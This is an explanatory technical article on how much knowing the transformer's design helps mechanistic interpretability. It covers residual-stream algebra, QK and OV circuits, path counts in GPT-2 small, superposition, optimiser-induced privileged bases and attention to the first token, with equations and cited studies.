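# How much knowing the transformer's design helps mechanistic interpretability

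## What is known about a transformer before it is opened

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Its main subject today is the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other language models. Engineers designed the transformer, so they know every operation it performs and the quantity that its training minimises. They did not choose its weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what those operations do to a particular text. An automatic procedure set the weights by working through a very large body of writing and correcting them a little at a time. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, says: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." It is hard to say how much knowing the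 design helps researchers find out what the network learned, partly because that knowledge usually comes with other advantages.

### One sentence through the network

A transformer's design is short. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, in fewer than 50 lines, including training and text generation. GPT-2 is a decoder-only transformer, which means that at each point in a text it predicts what comes next using only what came before. Most current language models follow the same plan. For example, given the first six words of "My grandma makes the best apple pie.", one of Phuong and Hutter's example sentences, the network must predict the seventh.

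A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. Real vocabularies consist of frequent word fragments such as "ing" and "cious" along with common whole words; for simplicity, let each of the six words be one token. The network has a learned vector (a list of numbers) for every vocabulary entry, called the token's embedding, and another for every position in the text, and it adds the two. If $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, its starting vector is

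$$e_t = W_e[:,x_t] + W_p[:,t],$$

where $W_e$ and $W_p$ are the two learned tables. Without the second term the network would see a bag of words with no order.

These six vectors are the beginning of the residual stream. Each token position has one vector, with hundreds of entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every later component reads the vectors and adds something to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), an early attempt to reverse-engineer small transformers, describes the stream as a communication channel because it does no processing of its own.

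The network then applies a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3, and each layer has two parts. Attention heads come first. At "apple", a head computes a query vector $q$ from the vector at that position. It also computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector for each position $t$ up to and including "apple". It compares the query with the keys and turns the results into weights that add up to one:

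$$\alpha_t = \frac{\exp(q^\top k_t/\sqrt{d})}{\sum_u \exp(q^\top k_u/\sqrt{d})},$$

where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the stream at "apple". In this way a head moves information from some positions to others. A mask excludes later positions, so nothing about "pie" can reach "apple", even in training, when the whole sentence is present. Some head may well bring information from "makes" or "best" over to "apple". The equations allow it, and only the weights settle whether it happens. Algebraically, the part of a head that sets where it attends (the QK circuit) separates from the part that sets what it copies (the OV circuit).

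Next comes the MLP layer, short for multilayer perceptron, which treats each position on its own. From the vector $h$ at "apple" it computes

$$W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$$

and adds the result to the stream. The entries of the long middle vector $\sigma(W_1 h + b_1)$ are the neurons, typically four for every dimension of the residual stream, and $\sigma$ is a simple curve that lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones to zero or close to it. Before either part of a layer reads the stream, layer normalisation puts each vector on a common scale: it subtracts the mean of the entries, divides by their standard deviation and applies a learned scale and offset.

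After the last layer, an unembedding matrix turns the vector at "apple" into a score for every vocabulary entry, and a softmax (the same exponentiate-and-divide step as in attention) turns the scores into probabilities. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the actual next token. If that token is "pie" and its probability was 50 per cent, the loss is about 0.69; at 1 per cent, it is about 4.6. Gradient descent then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on more text.

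Newer models vary some of these parts. Among the variants that Barez and colleagues list, Llama 3 has heads that share keys and values in groups and MLP layers with an extra gate, while DeepSeek-V3 splits its MLP layers into "experts" and uses only some of them for each token. These changes are also known before anyone examines the trained model. But neither the basic design nor its variants contain any information about English grammar or facts about the world.

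### Design, access and learned content

All of this is design knowledge, meaning what a researcher can know before examining any trained weights. Full access to a network means being able to read its weights, record its activations (the values that run through the network on a given text) and change any of them. Researchers can have design knowledge without full access. For example, OpenAI described the design of GPT-3 but did not release its weights, so outsiders knew how the model worked in general but could not examine its weights or activations.

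Several of interpretability's large advantages over neuroscience come from access to the network, not from knowledge of its design. *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), a well-known case for optimism by Chris Olah, a co-founder of Claude's maker, Anthropic, explains why his job is so much easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every neuron's response to millions of inputs, without noise and without tiring the subject. He can start from random noise and optimise an input until it strongly activates a neuron, which shows what causes the neuron to fire and not merely what tends to be present when it does. He can switch neurons off, force them on or edit single connections. Colleagues at other institutions can study the same network, so everyone who works on the image classifier InceptionV1 can agree that neuron 4c:447 detects cars. A laboratory could do all of this without knowing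 the network's design, provided that someone had built the tools to record and edit it.

Two of Olah's points do concern the design. The first is weight-tying. In image networks, engineers make many neurons share the same weights, with each neuron looking at a different patch of the picture. Olah estimates that this leaves about 1,000 distinct neurons for early vision in InceptionV1, few enough for people to study every one, against some 150 million in the corresponding area of the human brain. Transformers similarly use the same heads and MLP weights at every token position, rather than separate sets for "grandma" and "apple". Olah makes the second point in passing, saying that researchers can in principle reason from the weights to the behaviour because they have every connection strength and know how the network computes each neuron. To interpret a weight, one must know which value it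 multiplies and where the product goes, so reading weights depends on the design in a way that recording neurons does not.

In 2026 Olah made the comparison again, this time for language models, in a keynote at the neuroscience conference Cosyne. The talk is not public, but a neuroscientist who heard it describes it in *What's going on in computational neuroscience nowadays?* (2026) and agrees that language models are easier to study than brains. The reasons in that account again concern access: researchers have all the weights, can freeze and reset them, and can run far more tests than they could on any mouse.

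Someone can know a transformer's design and have access to the network without knowing what it learned. A person with GPT-2 on a laptop has both in full, but may have no idea why the model gives "pie" a higher probability than "tart".

### Features and how a network may hold them

Researchers have a small set of terms for what a network learns. A feature is a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents, such as the property that a passage is about food. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in activation space, meaning a pattern of values that is present more or less strongly. A more precise definition has been hard to find. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), Olah wants a definition that includes a "car detector" and excludes a "car and cat detector", which looks like an arbitrary mixture,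 but he does not claim to have found one.

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond strongly to several unrelated things. A researcher who sees such a neuron fire can't tell from that alone which of those things caused it. Interpretation would be easier in the ideal case with which *The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* begins, where each neuron stands for one feature and fires only for, say, the colour red or a dog's snout.

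In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. A dashboard with two lamps could show three warnings in a similar way. Low oil lights the left lamp, an open boot lights the right one, and a flat tyre lights both less brightly. This works well as long as the warnings rarely coincide. If the oil is low while the boot is open, both lamps light up and the driver may think a tyre is flat.

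A distributed feature is one that many neurons, heads or layers represent together, with no single component dedicated to it. It need not involve superposition, since a network can spread a feature over many neurons even when it has neurons to spare. Researchers observe polysemantic neurons, and superposition is one explanation of them. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis for large language models, and they point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even in networks with enough neurons for every feature.

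### A short recipe and a long result

*What does it mean to understand a neural network?* (Lillicrap and Kording, 2019) argues that people can understand a network's design without understanding the trained network. Fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, and people understand those lines well enough to teach them to students and adapt them to new problems. Training then produces millions of weights. Researchers can inspect every weight, so in a sense they have a complete description of the network, but nobody Lillicrap and Kording knew could explain how it tells a cat from a dog, except by pointing to the weights.

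Lillicrap and Kording base their argument on compressibility. Tic-tac-toe allows 255,168 games, but a player who follows three rules never loses. Any handful of rules for Go leaves out a great deal that would still improve one's play. A network that plays Go well has to reflect the complexity of the game, and a network that recognises everyday objects has to reflect many arbitrary facts about the world, such as that balloons are made of rubber or foil and that children and clowns tend to hold them. Engineers who tried to shrink image classifiers could not, at the time, easily get below about 100,000 free parameters, and people found the smaller networks no easier to read. Lillicrap and Kording also expected little from a middle level of description, such as temperature provides for a gas, because the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and the cells of a brain are not. They therefore proposed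 separating the architecture, the loss and the learning rule, which fit into a few equations that people can grasp, from the data and whatever training extracts from them, which do not.

If Lillicrap and Kording are right, design knowledge is most of the understanding anyone will get. But their argument is much stronger against a short explanation of the whole network than against a long one, or against a short explanation of one part. A network may store a million unrelated facts and still look each of them up by the same method, which could be simple to describe. They also allowed that people might one day understand a trained network, since people have all the information about it and can run any experiment they like.

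A more hopeful view compares a network to a compiled program, which a patient programmer can often work out from the binary without the source code. In his 2022 note, Olah matches the network's weights to the binary, the architecture to the processor that runs it, the activations to the program's memory, and neurons or feature directions to its variables. Engineers come to understand operating systems, even though these are also far too large to explain in a paragraph. Olah expects networks to be at least as hard to understand as a large program and promises no simple answers, so he disagrees with Lillicrap and Kording less than it first appears. They differ on whether the long description of a network can be divided into pieces that a person can understand one at a time. Olah considers this essential, and compares polysemantic neurons to a program with a strange memory layout.

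In this analogy, design knowledge is the processor's manual. A reader needs it to decode the binary's instructions but can't learn from it whether the binary is a game or a spreadsheet. In one respect, the analogy makes interpreting a network look easier than it is, because a person wrote the lost source code, usually with tidy variables, whereas no person wrote the program inside a network. Olah says in the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* that people cannot directly write a program that classifies images, but they can write a neural network that creates one. Elhage and colleagues ran into this difficulty early. They knew the MLP layer's equation as exactly as the attention head's, but they left MLP layers out of most of their study because they had had "much less success" in understanding them.

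### Telling the design's share

A finding about a trained transformer usually draws on both knowledge of its design and access to the model. To separate out the design's contribution, we can ask whether researchers could have made the finding without knowing the design, and whether the design alone would have been enough.

In the apple pie sentence, we know from the design alone that the vector at "apple" contains nothing drawn from the later word "pie", because the mask prevents it whatever the weights are. Anyone could run a certain model and discover that it gives "pie" a probability of 60 per cent, without knowing how the model is built. Most findings of interest depend partly on the design. Suppose that one head at "apple" attends mainly to "best", and that removing this head makes "pie" less likely. A researcher needs the design to know that there are heads to examine and what an attention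 weight does, but could not have worked out beforehand which head it is or which word it attends to.

Kinds of evidence differ in how much they bear on each of the two questions. A derivation from the equations needs only the design, so it holds for every setting of the weights but cannot identify what one network learned. Tracing a circuit in a particular model shows that heads and layers were useful units for describing it, though another way of dividing the model might have worked as well. Removing or altering a component tests such a description more directly, but the same procedure works on networks with very different designs. In toy models, researchers know the features because they chose the data, which makes superposition easy to see but does not show whether the same happens with real text. Methods that extract features from a large model's recorded activations may require little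 knowledge of the design beyond where to record them.

Researchers come closest to a controlled experiment by comparing a trained transformer with an untrained one, which has the same design but has learned nothing, or with a trained network of another type. They can also change the transformer's design and test whether it becomes easier to interpret. Even that test doesn't isolate the effect of the design, because a network with a different design learns different weights from the same text, and nobody knows how to change the design while holding fixed what the network learns.

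## What the equations alone show

Researchers can learn some things about a transformer from its equations alone. Elhage and colleagues rewrote the equations in a form that gives exactly the same outputs but is easier to reason about. The usual form is designed to run fast on hardware, while the rewritten one would be "horribly inefficient" to run. They acknowledge that most of the mathematics was not new, since Dong and colleagues had already derived the same structure of paths while studying what attention networks can express. Elhage and colleagues' contribution was to use it for reverse-engineering.

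### The stream as a sum

Since heads and MLP layers only ever add to the residual stream, the vector at a position after $L$ layers is its starting vector $e$ plus everything that the components have added since:

$$x^{L} = e + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\Big(m^{\ell} + \sum_{h} a^{\ell,h}\Big),$$

where $m^{\ell}$ is the output of the MLP in layer $\ell$ and $a^{\ell,h}$ is the output of head $h$ in that layer. GPT-2 small, the smallest version of GPT-2, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the final vector at "apple" is a sum of 157 vectors: one embedding, 144 head outputs and 12 MLP outputs. The unembedding matrix multiplies this sum, which is the same as multiplying each term separately and adding the results. Apart from a rescaling by layer normalisation, the score for "pie" is thus a sum of 157 numbers too, and anyone with access to the model can compute how much each component added directly. A head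 can also act indirectly, by changing what later components do, and its number in this sum leaves that out.

Textbooks usually present the heads of one layer as a joint operation. Each head in GPT-2 small produces a result vector $r^h$ with 64 entries. The standard recipe stacks the 12 results into one vector of 768 entries and multiplies it by a large output matrix $W_O$. Elhage and colleagues cut that matrix into 12 blocks of 64 columns:

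$$W_O\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \big[\,W_O^{1}\;\cdots\;W_O^{12}\,\big]\begin{bmatrix} r^{1}\\ \vdots\\ r^{12}\end{bmatrix} = \sum_{h=1}^{12} W_O^{h}\,r^{h}.$$

The heads of a layer work independently, and each adds its own vector to the residual stream, so researchers can remove one head without changing what the others in that layer do. This doesn't show that training gave each head its own job, since one could also split each head's block into 64 single columns and the sum would still be exact. It makes sense to stop at heads because the 64 columns share one attention pattern.

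Components in different layers do interact, but only through the stream. Suppose the MLP in layer 2 writes to the stream with a matrix $W_{\text{out}}^{2}$ and the MLP in layer 9 reads from it with $W_{\text{in}}^{9}$. The later layer reads the whole sum, so it reads each term of the sum, including what layer 2 wrote. The product

$$W_{\text{in}}^{9}\,W_{\text{out}}^{2}$$

is a table of virtual weights, with one entry for the direct connection from each neuron in layer 2 to each neuron in layer 9. GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons per layer, so the table has about 9.4 million entries. Such a table exists for every pair of layers whether or not the model makes any use of it. Two random matrices also have a product, and in a trained model some entries may be interference weights, mere by-products of features sharing dimensions.

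This linear structure is unusual. Even residual image networks (ResNets), the most similar design in wide use, apply a non-linear function either on the stream or whenever a layer reads from it, which prevents multiplying matrices across layers in this way.

### Where a head looks and what it copies

A head computes queries, keys and values by multiplying the stream by three matrices, $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$. If we substitute these into the attention formula, the queries, keys and values drop out and only two products remain:

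$$W_{QK} = W_Q^{\top}W_K, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_V.$$

The attention weight from position $i$ to position $j$, and the head's output at $i$, are then

$$A_{ij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{x_i^{\top} W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad a_i = \sum_{j\le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j .$$

The first formula is the QK circuit and the second contains the OV circuit. Suppose a head at "apple" puts an attention weight of 0.6 on "best". The QK circuit determines the 0.6, and the OV circuit determines the vector that the head copies from "best". The head would copy the same vector to any other position, multiplied by that position's weight on "best".

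The entries of a single key or query vector mean nothing by themselves. Multiplying $W_Q$ and $W_K$ by the same rotation changes every query and key, but leaves $W_{QK}$, and therefore the head's behaviour, unchanged.

The sizes of the matrices also limit what a head can do. In GPT-2 small, $W_{OV}$ is a 768-by-768 matrix, but its rank is at most 64 because it is the product of a 768-by-64 matrix and a 64-by-768 matrix. The head can therefore copy information from at most 64 independent directions of the stream. At least 704 other directions hold information it can't copy, whatever its weights. It can also write only to a 64-dimensional part of the stream, so two heads can write to completely separate parts and never affect one another, though whether a given pair does so depends on the weights.

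### Paths from input to output

In a small enough model, this algebra connects the weights directly to words. Elhage and colleagues trained transformers with one or two layers and no MLP layers, typically with 12 heads of size 64. In the one-layer model, write $t_i$ for a vector with a one at the vocabulary entry of token $i$ and zeros elsewhere. The scores for the next token are then

$$\text{scores}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h\sum_{j\le i} A^{h}_{ij}\;\big(W_U W_{OV}^{h} W_E\big)\, t_j ,$$

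where $W_E$ is the embedding table and $W_U$ the unembedding matrix. Position information is missing from the formula because these models used it only in computing queries and keys.

Each term is a path from an input token to the output. The first goes from the current token to the prediction without passing through a head, so it can only reflect which tokens tend to follow which. Every other term goes through exactly one head and involves three tokens: a source token somewhere earlier, the current token and the predicted token. Elhage and colleagues call this pattern a skip-trigram. In the apple pie sentence, for example, a head could attend from "apple" back to "best" and raise the score of "pie". We can conclude, without looking at any weights, that a one-layer attention-only transformer has only these two kinds of term.

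The weights then show which skip-trigrams a particular model learned. Many of them copy earlier text. One kind handles words that the tokeniser splits when no space comes before them. For example, "Ralph" at the start of a paragraph becomes "R" and "alph", and some heads attend from "R" to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". Other skip-trigrams encode facts, which nobody could have derived from the design. When "Israel" appears earlier and the current token is "K", a head raises the score of "nes", the next piece of "Knesset".

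The formula did, however, lead Elhage and colleagues to explain a kind of error that would be baffling from the model's outputs alone. The current token affects only how much a head attends to the source token. The source token alone determines which predictions the head raises. Take a head that raises both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". It must attend to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and copying from "keep" must raise both "mind" and "bay". So the same head also raises "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Another head or the direct path might correct the error, but this head can't avoid it. Elhage and colleagues found such errors frequently in the expanded weights of their models.

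Even for the one-layer model, an exact description is very long. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ for a single head has about 2.5 billion entries. Attention scores for different current tokens aren't on a common scale, and a zero in the table may only mean that another head has the same effect. Elhage and colleagues compare their understanding of the model to understanding a large database, where it's clear how a query works but nobody can keep all the contents in their head. Lillicrap and Kording expected something similar of trained networks in general.

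A second layer adds paths that go through two heads. One head might move information from "grandma" to "makes", and a head in the next layer might then move it to "apple". The pair acts as a single "virtual" head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two patterns and whose OV matrix is the product of the two OV matrices. Elhage and colleagues call this V-composition, because the second head uses the first one's output in its values. The second head can also use that output in its queries (Q-composition) or keys (K-composition), which changes where it attends, and K-composition makes induction heads possible.

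The algebra doesn't rank these possibilities, so Elhage and colleagues had to run their two-layer model to see which ones mattered. They recorded its attention patterns, then reran it with those patterns fixed and each head's output replaced by a saved value, so that only paths up to a chosen length could contribute. Virtual heads reduced the loss very little. They also compared the sizes of matrix products to see which heads composed. Even these needed checking despite having an exact formula, because a bug in the software made the first published diagram show less composition than there was.

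In GPT-2 small the list gets out of hand. Remove the MLP layers, hold the attention patterns fixed and ignore layer normalisation. A path then crosses each layer either through one of its 12 heads or straight along the stream, which makes 13 choices per layer and

$$13^{12} \approx 2.3\times 10^{13}$$

paths in all. Only one path avoids every head, 144 go through a single head and 9,504 go through two, but about three-quarters of the total go through 11 or 12. Someone who read one path per second would need more than 700,000 years. Every path has an exact formula, and they add up to the model's scores, but an untrained GPT-2 small has the same number of them, and the equations give no hint as to which ones training made large.

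Holding the attention patterns fixed also leaves out how the model computes them. A head's attention score depends on the residual stream at two positions, the query and the key, so it expands into a sum over pairs of paths, one to each position. For a head in the last layer, there are $13^{11}$ paths on each side, or about $3\times10^{24}$ pairs.

### Where the expansion stops

The expansion cannot pass through MLP layers, which have about two-thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, because each neuron applies a nonlinear function $\sigma$ to its input. Suppose $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero, and two earlier heads contribute 3 and −2 to a neuron's input. The neuron's output is 1. If $\sigma$ were applied to each contribution separately, the outputs would be 3 and 0, which add up to 3. How much of the 1 belongs to each head therefore depends on the rule chosen for dividing it.

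Researchers can still expand the equations on either side of the activation function. A neuron's input is linear in the residual stream, so it splits into contributions from tokens and heads just as the scores do. A last-layer neuron's effect on the scores is also linear. If the neurons had clear meanings, Elhage and colleagues could have worked out what each one represents, how the network computes it and what uses it, as earlier researchers did with image networks. The design gave them reason to expect clear meanings, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons a privileged basis, and because there are four times as many neurons as stream dimensions. But they found the neurons hard to interpret, apart from some about 5 per cent of the way through the model that responded to clusters of similar short phrases.

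Layer normalisation is a smaller obstacle. Subtracting the mean is a linear operation that removes one direction from the vector, and researchers can merge the learned scale and offset into the neighbouring matrices. The remaining step, division by the standard deviation, multiplies every term in the sum by the same number, but that number depends on the whole vector. If one head's output is very large, the other components' contributions shrink. Elhage and colleagues treat this as a variable reweighting of the paths, and acknowledge that this makes paths through different layers hard to compare. Some later researchers removed layer normalisation altogether.

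In *Every Component is a Lookup*, Chen, van Stein and Plaat (2026) use the same algebra to trace a prediction back to the input tokens. Their method splits the credit for the prediction among earlier components, then splits each component's share among the components that fed it, until all the credit rests on the tokens. It follows both attention scores and neuron inputs, divides each contribution by the standard deviation of the full vector to account for layer normalisation, and drops paths that carry very little credit. It needs activations from only one run of the model. They tested it on GPT-2 small with 100 prompts such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Bob gave a drink to", and it gave the most credit to the correct name, here "Alice", in 97 per cent of them.

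The sum at each step follows from the transformer's design, but the rules for dividing credit don't, so the resulting explanation is partly a matter of convention. Chen and colleagues compare six versions of these rules, which differ, for example, in whether credit passes back through a head's keys only or through its queries and values as well. They also add a constant to stop the credit from exploding where large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel.

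### Too many neurons for the stream

Elhage and colleagues based another expectation about trained models on a simple count. Halfway through a 50-layer model, 25 MLP layers have written to the stream, each with four neurons per stream dimension. These layers have 100 times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions to carry their output, and the later layers have about 100 times as many neurons reading from it. In GPT-2 small, the first six layers have 18,432 neurons in total, and the stream has 768 dimensions.

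Even without training a model, we can tell from this count that the residual stream is likely to be crowded. How crowded it gets depends on what the network learns, since many neurons may be silent at any one time, and some may write nearly the same thing or something that only the next layer needs. Elhage and colleagues did find signs of crowding. Some neurons write roughly the opposite of what they read, which would delete it from the stream, and some heads that attend mainly to their own position seem to do the same. But in models with a wide stream, embeddings and unembeddings mostly occupied a small fraction of the dimensions, which leaves more room for everything else. The count is a reason to look for superposition, but it can't show that a model uses it.

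### A failed prediction about axes

The equations imply that if you multiply every matrix that writes to the residual stream by a rotation $R$, and compensate with $R^{\top}$ in every matrix that reads from it, all the numbers in the stream change but every score stays the same. Elhage and colleagues therefore concluded in 2021 that the stream has no privileged basis, so there is no reason for a feature to line up with a single coordinate rather than any other direction. The activations of neurons do have a privileged basis, because $\sigma$ acts on them one at a time.

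Trained models did not look like this. Tim Dettmers found that certain coordinates of the stream in large transformers take values up to 20 times as large as any other. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) found the same in a 200-million-parameter model, where 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates in a typical layer had extreme values. The equations make it puzzling that such large values lie along the axes at all, which is a less obvious question than what these coordinates represent. A large vector in a random direction would spread over all 1,280 coordinates, and none of them would stand out.

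The researchers tested whether features point in random directions by measuring the kurtosis of the stream vectors, which is the average fourth power of the entries' deviations from their mean, divided by the square of their variance. If the directions are random, the entries should roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one entry holds nearly all of a vector's magnitude, the kurtosis is close to the number of coordinates. The model's values were far above 3. When the researchers applied a random rotation to the recorded vectors, the kurtosis fell almost exactly to 3, as expected.

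They then looked for what made the axes special. Ordinary layer normalisation depends slightly on the choice of coordinates, since it learns a separate scale for each one, but the extreme values remained when they trained a model with a single shared scale. Rounding errors were another possible cause, but rotating the weights of a trained model hardly changed its loss. Finally, they trained models with a fixed random rotation wherever a layer reads from or writes to the stream. When all layers shared one rotation, the extreme values disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the coordinates in which the layers did their computing. When each layer had a different rotation, the extreme values almost vanished. Both models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need special axes to work well.

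That left the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. In plain gradient descent, the change is proportional to the gradient, so rotating the coordinates only rotates the change. Adam, the most common optimiser for transformers, keeps a running average of the squared gradient for each weight and divides by its square root, which gives every weight its own step size. Its first step has roughly the same size in every coordinate where the gradient isn't zero. If the gradient is $(1, 0)$, that step has length 1 in suitable units. If the coordinates are rotated by 45 degrees, the same gradient is $(0.71, 0.71)$ and the step has length 1.41. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes how two transformers that differ only by a rotation give identical outputs throughout training with gradient descent, but not with Adam.

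Elhage, Lasenby and Olah only tentatively identified Adam as the cause of the privileged basis, because they had reached that conclusion by elimination. Caples and Neuhaus (2024) tested it directly in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* by training the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories twice. With Adam, the kurtosis rose to more than 100 above that of a normal distribution. With gradient descent and momentum, it stayed close to the normal value, though training took about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Caples and Neuhaus called the result conclusive.

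Later experiments with larger models make it look less simple. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, also named adaptive optimisers such as Adam as the main cause. They built a variant, OrthoAdam, that rotates each gradient into a random basis, computes Adam's averages there and rotates the result back. Their tests on a GPT-2 model with about 130 million parameters included these combinations, where the modified softmax lets a head attend to nothing:

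| Optimiser | Scale in normalisation | Softmax | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | one per coordinate | modified | 230 |
| Adam | single | modified | 140 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | single | modified | 5.0 |
| OrthoAdam | single | modified | 3.0 |
| OrthoAdam | one per coordinate | modified | 381 |
| OrthoAdam | single | standard | 323 |

Adam produced extreme values even with a single scale, so the 2023 experiment showed that separate scales weren't necessary for the effect. It didn't rule them out as a cause, and separate scales also produced extreme values without ordinary Adam. They had looked harmless in the algebra because one can merge them into the neighbouring matrices after training, but during training they are separate weights tied to particular coordinates.

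The last row is harder to explain. Softmax works across token positions and treats all the stream's coordinates alike, so it may well explain why some vectors become large, but not why they lie along an axis. In Kaul and colleagues' longer training runs, OrthoAdam with the standard softmax left most of the extreme values at the first token, where kurtosis was still 446, compared with 20 at the other positions.

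Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, tested the idea on models with 1.4 billion parameters. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3, so a bell curve scores 0. A model trained with Adam scored 1,819. Replacing Adam in every layer with Muon, an optimiser that doesn't scale individual coordinates, lowered the score to 361. It fell to 0.04 only when they combined Muon with a single normalisation scale and an extra learned matrix next to the embeddings. They didn't change the softmax, and many heads still attended heavily to a few tokens, which suggests that the standard softmax is not enough to create special axes.

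Researchers also disagree about whether the extreme values do something useful. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (2026) says they do. Normalisation divides by the overall size of a vector, so one huge entry scales down all the others, and the paper reports that removing it harms the model. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that models with 160 and 290 million parameters rebuilt the extreme values inside a separate channel set aside for the model's answer, and takes this as evidence that the values have a function. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes them as present in every trained model examined so far, though it cites the model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual extreme values.

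These findings are easier to reconcile if we separate the size of the values from their alignment with the coordinate axes. To scale down its other features, a model needs a large vector, but that vector could point in any direction. That function would explain the vector's size, and the optimiser and the separate scales would explain why it lies along an axis. Kurtosis measures only the alignment, so it would miss a large vector spread evenly over all coordinates.

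Inside each head, too, what a network computes does not determine how it trains. The attention scores depend on $W_Q$ and $W_K$ only through their product, so two models that differ only in how they split that product compute the same function. Singh (2026) trained such pairs in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*. They remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but separated at the first step under Adam, and by the end of training their QK products differed by 56 per cent in relative size.

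The 2021 algebra was right about what the network computes. The prediction about axes failed because it also required training to treat all rotated versions of a network alike. Adam's formula was public, so someone could have predicted special axes in advance, but Elhage, Lasenby and Olah turned to it only after the extreme values had appeared in trained models. Even with the formula, no one could have predicted which coordinates would be special or whether they would represent anything. Kaul and colleagues regard the coordinates as artefacts because they are the same for every input, while Caples and Neuhaus mention early evidence that learned features line up with them.

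Kaul and colleagues had more success using the design to explain why so many heads attend mainly to the first token. Softmax forces a head's attention weights to add up to one, so the head must attend somewhere even when no token is relevant, and because of the mask, the first token is the only one that every position can attend to. When they added 1 to the denominator of the softmax, so that the weights could all be small, the first token's share of attention fell from 46 to 4 per cent. In another model, they removed the mask among the first ten tokens, and a single token still dominated, but it was now the fifth. The equations explain why there should be a default token, but not why it was the fifth in this case.

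### From eigenvalues to features

The 2021 derivation gave exact matrices but no good way to describe their contents. To find heads that copy, Elhage and colleagues computed the eigenvalues of $W_U W_{OV} W_E$, the table that links attended tokens to predicted ones. A positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own scores. A random matrix should have about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones, but the eigenvalues skewed strongly positive for 10 of the 12 heads in their one-layer model, and these heads appeared to be copying. They warned that this wasn't proof, because a head's matrix can have only positive eigenvalues even if attending to some tokens lowers those tokens' scores.

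In a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), which the company asks readers to treat like informal remarks at a lab meeting, Olah explains that he and his colleagues used eigenvalues because they could not yet extract features from superposition. He now describes the same heads in terms of features. A copying head turns a feature X into a feature "say X", which makes the model produce X. A previous-token head turns X into "the previous token was X". An induction head copies too, and its QK circuit matches X at the current position with "the previous token was X" at an earlier one.

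If we labeled the rows and columns of a copying head's OV matrix with features, the large entries would lie roughly on the diagonal, and such a matrix tends to have positive eigenvalues. In 2021, researchers used token embeddings as a rough substitute for the features of early layers, and unembeddings for the "say X" features of late layers, which is why the eigenvalue test for copying worked best in small models. The formulas for $W_{QK}$ and $W_{OV}$ are the same in the token-based and feature-based accounts, but the second adds feature labels, which researchers have to get from a trained model.

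## What the training loss predicts

A transformer's training loss is as much a part of its design as its matrices are. Researchers who know the loss can work out exactly what a network would have to output to reach the lowest possible value, but usually not how it would compute those outputs.

### The smallest transformer

Elhage and colleagues start with a transformer that has no layers. It embeds the current token and then unembeds it, so its scores for the next token are one column of the matrix product $W_U W_E$. Nothing moves information between positions, so the model predicts from the current token alone. The best it can do is learn bigram statistics, which are how often one token follows another.

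Suppose that in the training text "pie" follows "apple" 60 per cent of the time, "juice" 30 per cent and "tree" 10 per cent. Write $p_b$ for these frequencies and $q_b$ for the model's probabilities. The average loss after "apple" is

$$-\sum_b p_b \log q_b \;=\; -\sum_b p_b \log p_b \;+\; \sum_b p_b \log\frac{p_b}{q_b}.$$

The first sum on the right depends only on the text and comes to about 0.90. The second is never negative, and it is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the true frequencies. A model that gives 80, 15 and 5 per cent has a loss of about 1.00, and a model that is certain of "pie" has an infinite loss, because sooner or later "juice" turns up. Softmax exponentiates the scores, so to match the frequencies the model needs

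$$(W_U W_E)_{b,a} = \log p(b \mid a) + c_a,$$

where $a$ is the current token and $c_a$ can be any number, since adding the same amount to every score changes no probability. The score for "pie" must therefore exceed the score for "juice" by $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

A real model can only approximate this table. With a stream of 768 dimensions, the product has a rank of at most 768, far less than a table for 50,000 tokens might need. A pair that never occurs would also need a score of minus infinity. Only the product affects the scores, as with a head's query and key matrices. Someone with the training text could therefore fill in the ideal table without inspecting the model, but could not say what vector the model uses for "apple".

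Larger transformers contain the same product as their direct path from input to output, but the prediction is weaker for them because heads and MLP layers also supply some of the bigram statistics, and the direct path supplies the rest. Elhage and colleagues found that the direct path often covers pairs that don't follow from a general rule of grammar, such as "Obama" after "Barack".

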